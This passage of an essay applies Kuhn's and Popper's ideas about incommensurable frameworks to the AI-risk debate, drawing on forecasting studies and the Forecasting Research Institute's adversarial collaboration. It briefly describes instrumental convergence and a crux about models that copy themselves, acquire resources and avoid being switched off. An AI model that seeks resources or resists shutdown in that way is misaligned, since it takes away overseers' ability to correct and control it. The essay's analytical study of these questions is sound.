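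A second comparison points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, and that teams consistently do better. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is fair and bears directly on a prediction about teams. The Metaculus results only partly answer it, because they use fresh forecasts from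 ten people but take the median instead of having the ten argue with one another.

The human forecasts in such comparisons are no longer purely human, because top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, as De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He used to believe that forecasting depended heavily on judgement gained from life experience. He now thinks that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

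Neither comparison shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained human teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year, and a modest further improvement would cast doubt on the prediction. Both comparisons also cover much more than geopolitics, and Metaculus asked, for instance, how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

Some people who expect superhuman AI reject the forecasting test. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) predicts that AI will eventually be far better than people at most things but only slightly better at forecasting, because most events that people care about are nearly as chaotic as next month's weather. Its author had worked on a study of American football, baseball and film takings, in which prediction markets did only slightly better than polls or simple statistical models. On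 this view, failing to beat people at forecasting is like failing to beat them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A plateau at the human level would be evidence about how predictable events such as elections are, and wouldn't show whether AI could outdo people at research. The author and Alexander both understand the prediction, but they disagree about what it would prove if it came true.

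### Other words at cross-purposes

A similar misunderstanding arises over adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is spreading unusually fast. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, counts users instead and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Doctors who check treatment plans with a chatbot are evidence of rapid adoption if one counts users, but they matter little if one counts hours or waits for hospitals to reorganise their work. Both sides can state both measures. Alexander argues that hours are the wrong measure because a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session, and his opponents can assess that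 reason.

Both sides mean the same thing by recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI would build better AI, but they disagree about how much depends on it. Alexander calls it the key disagreement and is surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor say so little about it. They explain that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, so a better design would not remove them. They offer this as another example of the two sides talking past each other, but learning each other's language would not resolve this disagreement.

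"Superintelligence" is the best candidate for a real difference of concepts. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale running from animals through people to machines, and they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. On this view, asking when AI will become far more intelligent than people is a bit like asking a Ptolemaic astronomer how fast the Earth moves. Alexander replies that although nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and an AI might exceed people as Mozart exceeded the shrew.

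The two sides can discuss AI risk without the disputed word "intelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor propose to talk instead about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Alexander doubts that the dispute over intelligence matters much, because Narayanan and Kapoor eventually agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing. Both sides can then ask whether AI systems might gain power that people could not take back. Kuhn's astronomers could not drop the word "planet" so easily, because their theories were about planets.

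Two meanings of the word "threat" caused confusion in a June 2023 debate held by the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. LeCun suggested that there was no such threat because researchers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would solve it. LeCun meant the danger that remains after precautions, and Tegmark and Bengio meant the danger that makes precautions necessary, so both sides could have been right.

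The speakers also discussed how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is a claim about priorities and leaves open whether the threat exists. A careful moderator could have cleared up most of this confusion in an evening. But LeCun believed he knew, in outline, how to build human-level AI that would stay subservient. Pessimists doubt that anyone knows how to do this, and not because they misunderstand him.

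### Schools without a shared paradigm

In Kuhn's main examples, a scientific community gives up one established paradigm for another. Probably neither side of the AI dispute has such a paradigm. AI safety researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term they take from Kuhn's account of sciences before their first general agreement.

Kuhn's example was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when almost every important experimenter had his own view of its nature. One group took attraction, and the production of electricity by rubbing, as the basic phenomena. Another thought repulsion was just as basic as attraction. Others were most interested in conduction and treated electricity as a fluid that ran through some materials. Each school explained its favourite effects well and had trouble with the rest. Each writer had to justify the subject from its foundations,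 and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. After Benjamin Franklin and his followers gave a good account of the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge, most researchers shared a starting point and could move on to more detailed problems.

Kuhn's account of competing schools in a field without a shared paradigm fits the AI dispute better than the example of Ptolemy and Copernicus does. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of earlier technologies such as electricity, and find AI's social effects harder to foresee than its technical progress. *AI 2027* starts from trends in what AI systems can do, and gives self-improvement the central role. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that companies grow AI systems through training and do not understand the result, so they see no hope of controlling anything smarter than people. Each school has cases that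 suit it, and each goes back to first principles when it addresses the public. There are also more than two schools, because the optimists have never agreed among themselves.

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn allowed that early schools have paradigms too, and said that a science matures when it gets the kind of paradigm that supports steady puzzle-solving. People in rival schools can therefore misunderstand one another much as people in rival paradigms do. But the comparison with early electrical research makes it less surprising that pessimists and optimists can borrow from each other and share parts of their views. It also suggests that better translation may do less to end the dispute than a striking result that one school can explain and the others want to use.

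### Popper's charge and the declined reply

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Karl Popper attacked as dangerous what he called the "myth of the framework", the belief that people can argue rationally only if they already share basic assumptions. He granted that everyone is at any moment a prisoner of their theories and language, but only in a weak sense, because anyone who tries can break out into a better and roomier framework. He also pointed out that many Chinese and Hopi speakers have mastered English. He thought people who accept the myth mistake a difficulty for an impossibility, which excuses them from facing criticism.

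Kuhn replied in the same volume that people who have learned a language may still struggle to translate it, the distinction he relied on again in 1983. He also remarked that if people could step into someone else's framework whenever they liked, his critics should have had less trouble stepping into his. His reply shows that understanding an opponent can be hard, but it doesn't justify failing to try.

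Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to answer Alexander point by point looks at first like a clear instance of what Popper had in mind. They had said that their original essay aimed at "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" (quoted in the critical response *AI is Not Normal Technology*, 2026). An author who only states a worldview can easily avoid any objection.

But their guide goes on to answer Alexander on self-improvement and forecasting, and promises a further essay on the speed of adoption. They also say they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year. They prefer these because each side can immediately ask what the other means, and because people are more willing to ask stupid questions when they know the recording will be edited before anyone else hears it. This is roughly how people learn a language from its speakers. Outsiders can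 check a written reply against the original more easily than they can check an edited conversation, but preferring conversation doesn't excuse anyone from criticism, so Popper's charge fails on this count.

It has more force against what the guide says about scenarios. Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors press Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, or in whatever year they expect AI to have transformed it, and regard their refusal as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that forecasting by scenario is meaningful only within their opponents' worldview. That response alone would dismiss a question because of who asked it, but they also argue that human and political choices could still lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Alexander can weigh that argument without adopting their worldview, and he may well reply that scenarios are meant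 for uncertain futures. Both sides understand what a scenario is, but they disagree about whether a good theory has to supply one, much as the followers of Descartes and Newton disagreed about whether a theory of gravity had to supply its cause.

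## Do the two sides share standards of evidence?

The dispute over scenarios is about standards of evidence, but it involves only a few writers, who chose what to argue about. To study the wider dispute under more controlled conditions, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration* in April and May 2023. In such a project, people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

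The institute recruited eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics". The concerned participants were AI-risk pessimists, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and their estimates of the risk ranged from 4 to 65 percent. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. All eleven had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Most were not complacent, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

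The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median pessimist 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs by video call every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year.

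### What eight weeks of argument changed

The estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the pessimists' fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even the pessimists' drop had little to do with the sceptics. Six pessimists lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

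Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Pessimists correctly reported that sceptics think that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theory. Sceptics correctly reported that pessimists think that nobody knows how to control advanced AI and that companies have reasons to be careless.

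The pessimists' own list began with the argument that *survival* would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out this argument. It is the mirror image of the sceptics' own favourite argument, so they may have understood the parts of the pessimists' case better than its starting point. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them.

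The institute's participants were unusually well informed. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining terms may therefore still help in the wider field, even though it did little for the institute's participants.

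Although their headline forecasts differed, the groups also gave similar answers to other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median pessimist gave an 88 percent chance. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and pessimists 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable.

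That second agreement is limited, because the two groups expect such an outcome at very different times. Pessimists gave it a 35 percent chance of happening before 2100. Sceptics gave it 7.6 percent and put most of their probability after 2200. The median pessimist expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Some sceptics thought that the last few percent of tasks, especially physical work, would hold AI back for a long time. A policy-maker planning for this century would get very different advice from the two groups.

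### Theory, precedent and the burden of proof

Sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. They preferred to start from how often comparable events have happened, and in their experience the world usually changes slowly. Pessimists answered that nothing comparable has happened, or that the right comparison is with the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

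One pessimist described the difference as a choice of default. Sceptics reason that extinction requires several things to happen, and they multiply the modest probabilities of each to get a tiny one. Pessimists reason the same way about survival and conclude that it is unlikely. Both calculations are valid if the inputs are right, so the two sides disagree about which outcome needs a special explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves. Kuhn's astronomers similarly all wanted a simple theory but disagreed about what counted as simple.

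The groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) were to halve their risk estimates by 2030, the median pessimist's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained. Sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters. The sceptics' other leading cruxes concerned new technologies able to cause extinction and AI systems caught seeking power, while the pessimists' concerned progress in alignment and war between major powers.

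The two sides seem to share standards of evidence but weigh them differently. Both accepted that theories can mislead and precedents can fail, and a few people changed their estimates in response to the kind of argument their own side favoured less. One pessimist lowered a risk estimate after learning that early humans had been less deadly to related species than he or she had thought. One sceptic raised a risk estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, but later lowered it again, expecting regulation to slow the technology.

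There is less evidence for a *general* difference in standards, because the institute asked only about AI. One reader of its summary objected that if pessimists trust long theoretical arguments about AI but not about other subjects, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whereas the other side can cite the historical record. If that is right, the pessimists' style of argument comes from the position they are defending. Both explanations are plausible, and a study of the same people on an unrelated subject could help distinguish between them.

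### Why a good crux may close so little of the gap

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on the best of them. Nearly all were due to be settled by 2030. The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap for a typical pair.

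That sounds like a sign that evidence hardly matters to the participants. Some simple arithmetic shows why it need not be. Suppose both sides give a crux the same probability, *p*. Call the gap between their risk estimates *g*₁ if the crux happens and *g*₀ if it doesn't. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so

today's gap = *p* × *g*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *g*₀.

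The right-hand side is also the gap they should expect once the answer is known. If the crux would bring them closer in one case, it must move them further apart in the other. (If they would swap places in one of the cases, the expected gap is larger than today's.) A crux can therefore shrink the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is.

In an invented example where the two sides disagree, a pessimist gives the crux a 40 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 10 percent.

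| | Pessimist's risk estimate | Sceptic's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.88 |
| If the crux happens | 26% | 0.75% | 25.25 |
| If it does not | 16% | 0.05% | 15.95 |

Both forecasters are consistent, since 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20 and 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.12. They also agree that the crux, if it happens, is a reason to be more worried. Yet in that case the gap between them widens from 19.88 to 25.25 percentage points, even though the sceptic's estimate grows sixfold. If we average their probabilities for the crux to get 25 percent, the expected gap is 0.25 × 25.25 + 0.75 × 15.95, or about 18.3 points. Resolving a question that both sides regard as important would therefore close an expected 8 percent or so of the gap.

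Each side also expects the other's estimate to change more than its own. The sceptic's probabilities imply that the pessimist's estimate will probably fall, ending up at 17 percent on average. The pessimist's probabilities imply that the sceptic's estimate will rise to 0.33 percent on average. Neither side expects its own estimate to change on average. This isn't stubbornness, because a forecaster who expected to end up with a higher estimate should already have raised it.

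The institute's 5 percent comes from a different scale. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement by how much each forecaster would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For the METR crux, their typical pair was a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a pessimist at 22.9 percent. The two gave the crux chances of 15 and 31.5 percent, and Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22 percent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. On the logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 percent. They then report that the gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, which is 22.7 reduced by 5.35 percent. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, a fall of about one point rather than the published 1.2. This small correction doesn't change their conclusion. Their way of combining probabilities would make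 the expected gap in the invented example about 17.9 points instead of 18.3, and the result about equal probabilities also holds on their scale.

A very low estimate of the risk further limits how much someone can expect to revise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. We should therefore expect consistent sceptics to forecast only small changes in their estimates, whatever their standards of evidence. Several cruxes together might change those estimates more, but the institute did not ask for forecasts that combined them.

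It is also unclear how well people can predict their own reactions. Participants first spent ten minutes considering what they would conclude if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median pessimist said the risk would then be 37 percent. When pessimists returned to the question for about an hour, their median was 17 percent, lower than their estimate without any such disasters. Pessimists also often said that new policies would barely affect their views, although policy had changed the views of several of them during the project.

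### What forecasters have learned since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to threats to humanity. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

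This doesn't settle whose judgement to trust, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions resolved so far, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with a person's estimates of long-term risk. The AI results count against the superforecasters' expectations of how fast AI would improve, but they are much weaker evidence about whether capable AI would be dangerous. In the 2023 project, progress in ability alone changed people's risk estimates little. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10 percent if it did not.

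The gap between superforecasters and experts on AI's expected importance has narrowed. A separate panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the difference. If AI that outdoes professionals at nearly all non-physical work arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

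The two groups also have similar views of moderate harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gives a 70 percent chance, and the median expert a 62 percent chance, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly.

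None of this shows that the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds about extinction, because the institute asked a different panel different questions. Panel members also interpreted the same event differently. When Anthropic, a leading AI company, withheld its Mythos model from general release, some took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict a release. Others argued that voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. Still, the superforecasters' shift fits the sceptics' earlier statement that they would respond more readily to what AI systems did than to arguments about what the systems might do.

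### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems, claims that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it. If that were true, the two sides would have no shared test. Mechanize has a commercial interest in rapid AI progress, but that doesn't make the claim wrong.

A pessimist in the institute's project, who put the chance of extinction near 60 percent, gave a partial reply in advance. The participant explained that people would by default lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that the planet's fate would then depend on those systems' aims. The estimate didn't assume any particular chain of events. Such a forecast can be reasonable even if nobody can describe how extinction would happen, just as someone can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing the moves.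 But outsiders have little to check before the outcome, and nobody would be alive to confirm the forecast if it came true.

The pessimists' conditional forecasts are a better answer, because in them the pessimists name observations that would reassure them. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower their median forecast from 25 to 2 percent. Sceptics may give that test little weight, since the pessimists would choose the panel that judged it. Another test is easier for outsiders to check. If developers built a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, and could give a theoretical explanation of why it never would, the pessimists' median forecast would fall to 8 percent.

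Critics can fairly reply that pessimists barely lower their estimates when the abilities they fear most fail to appear. If METR found no model able to copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030, the median pessimist's estimate of the risk would fall only from 25 to about 23 percent. But this pessimist gave METR only a 25 percent chance of finding such a model, so not finding one would be no great surprise. Pessimists also disagreed about what finding one would mean. Some thought it would show that danger was near, while others would be reassured that tests were good enough to catch it. Each view is consistent on its own, but a pessimist who treated both the finding and its absence as bad news would deserve Mechanize's charge.

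The charge is stronger against people who are nearly certain. Yudkowsky has put the chance of doom at 99.5 percent, and someone with that estimate can consistently give at most a 1 percent chance of ever coming down to even odds. They may still name evidence that would change their mind, but they cannot expect to see it. The same is true of the sceptic who began the project at one in a hundred million.

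### Priors, motives and loyalties

Two people can share every rule of reasoning and still reach very different conclusions if they start from different *priors*, their estimates before seeing the evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and a pessimist puts it at 20 percent. Both then see evidence that they consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, each multiplies the odds by ten. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 1.2 percent and the pessimist's to about 71 percent, so the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To reach 20 percent, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

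Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors cannot disagree once their estimates and rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites the theorem but warns that the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and that assumption plainly fails here. Different priors explain the institute's numbers well without incommensurability. But the priors differ partly because one group started from the usual pace of technological change and the other from what humans did to other species. The groups share no rule for choosing between these comparisons, so differences in priors are partly differences in how people weigh standards.

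Differences in moral values seem to matter less. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong and colleagues analysed arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and classified their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. They traced the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises, especially about whether people can design a complex system to behave safely or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but if the finding holds more widely, it is encouraging, because experiments can provide evidence about causes.

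People may also believe what suits them. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 to 2 percent. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but superforecasters have a stake too, because their reputation depends on methods that the pessimists consider unsuited to this problem. Such motives could explain why either group won't change its view, but they don't show which group is mistaken.

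Group loyalty is harder to distinguish from good judgement. For each group, the most informative crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons than that they were deferring to friends. One sceptic doubled an estimate simply because most others had given higher ones, which could be conformity or a sensible use of other people's judgement.

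Failure to converge is also common where nobody suspects incommensurable paradigms. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a shift, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. The institute had also chosen its participants because they disagreed strongly, and gave them mostly arguments and little new evidence. Under those conditions, even people with the same standards would probably still disagree after two months, as these participants did.
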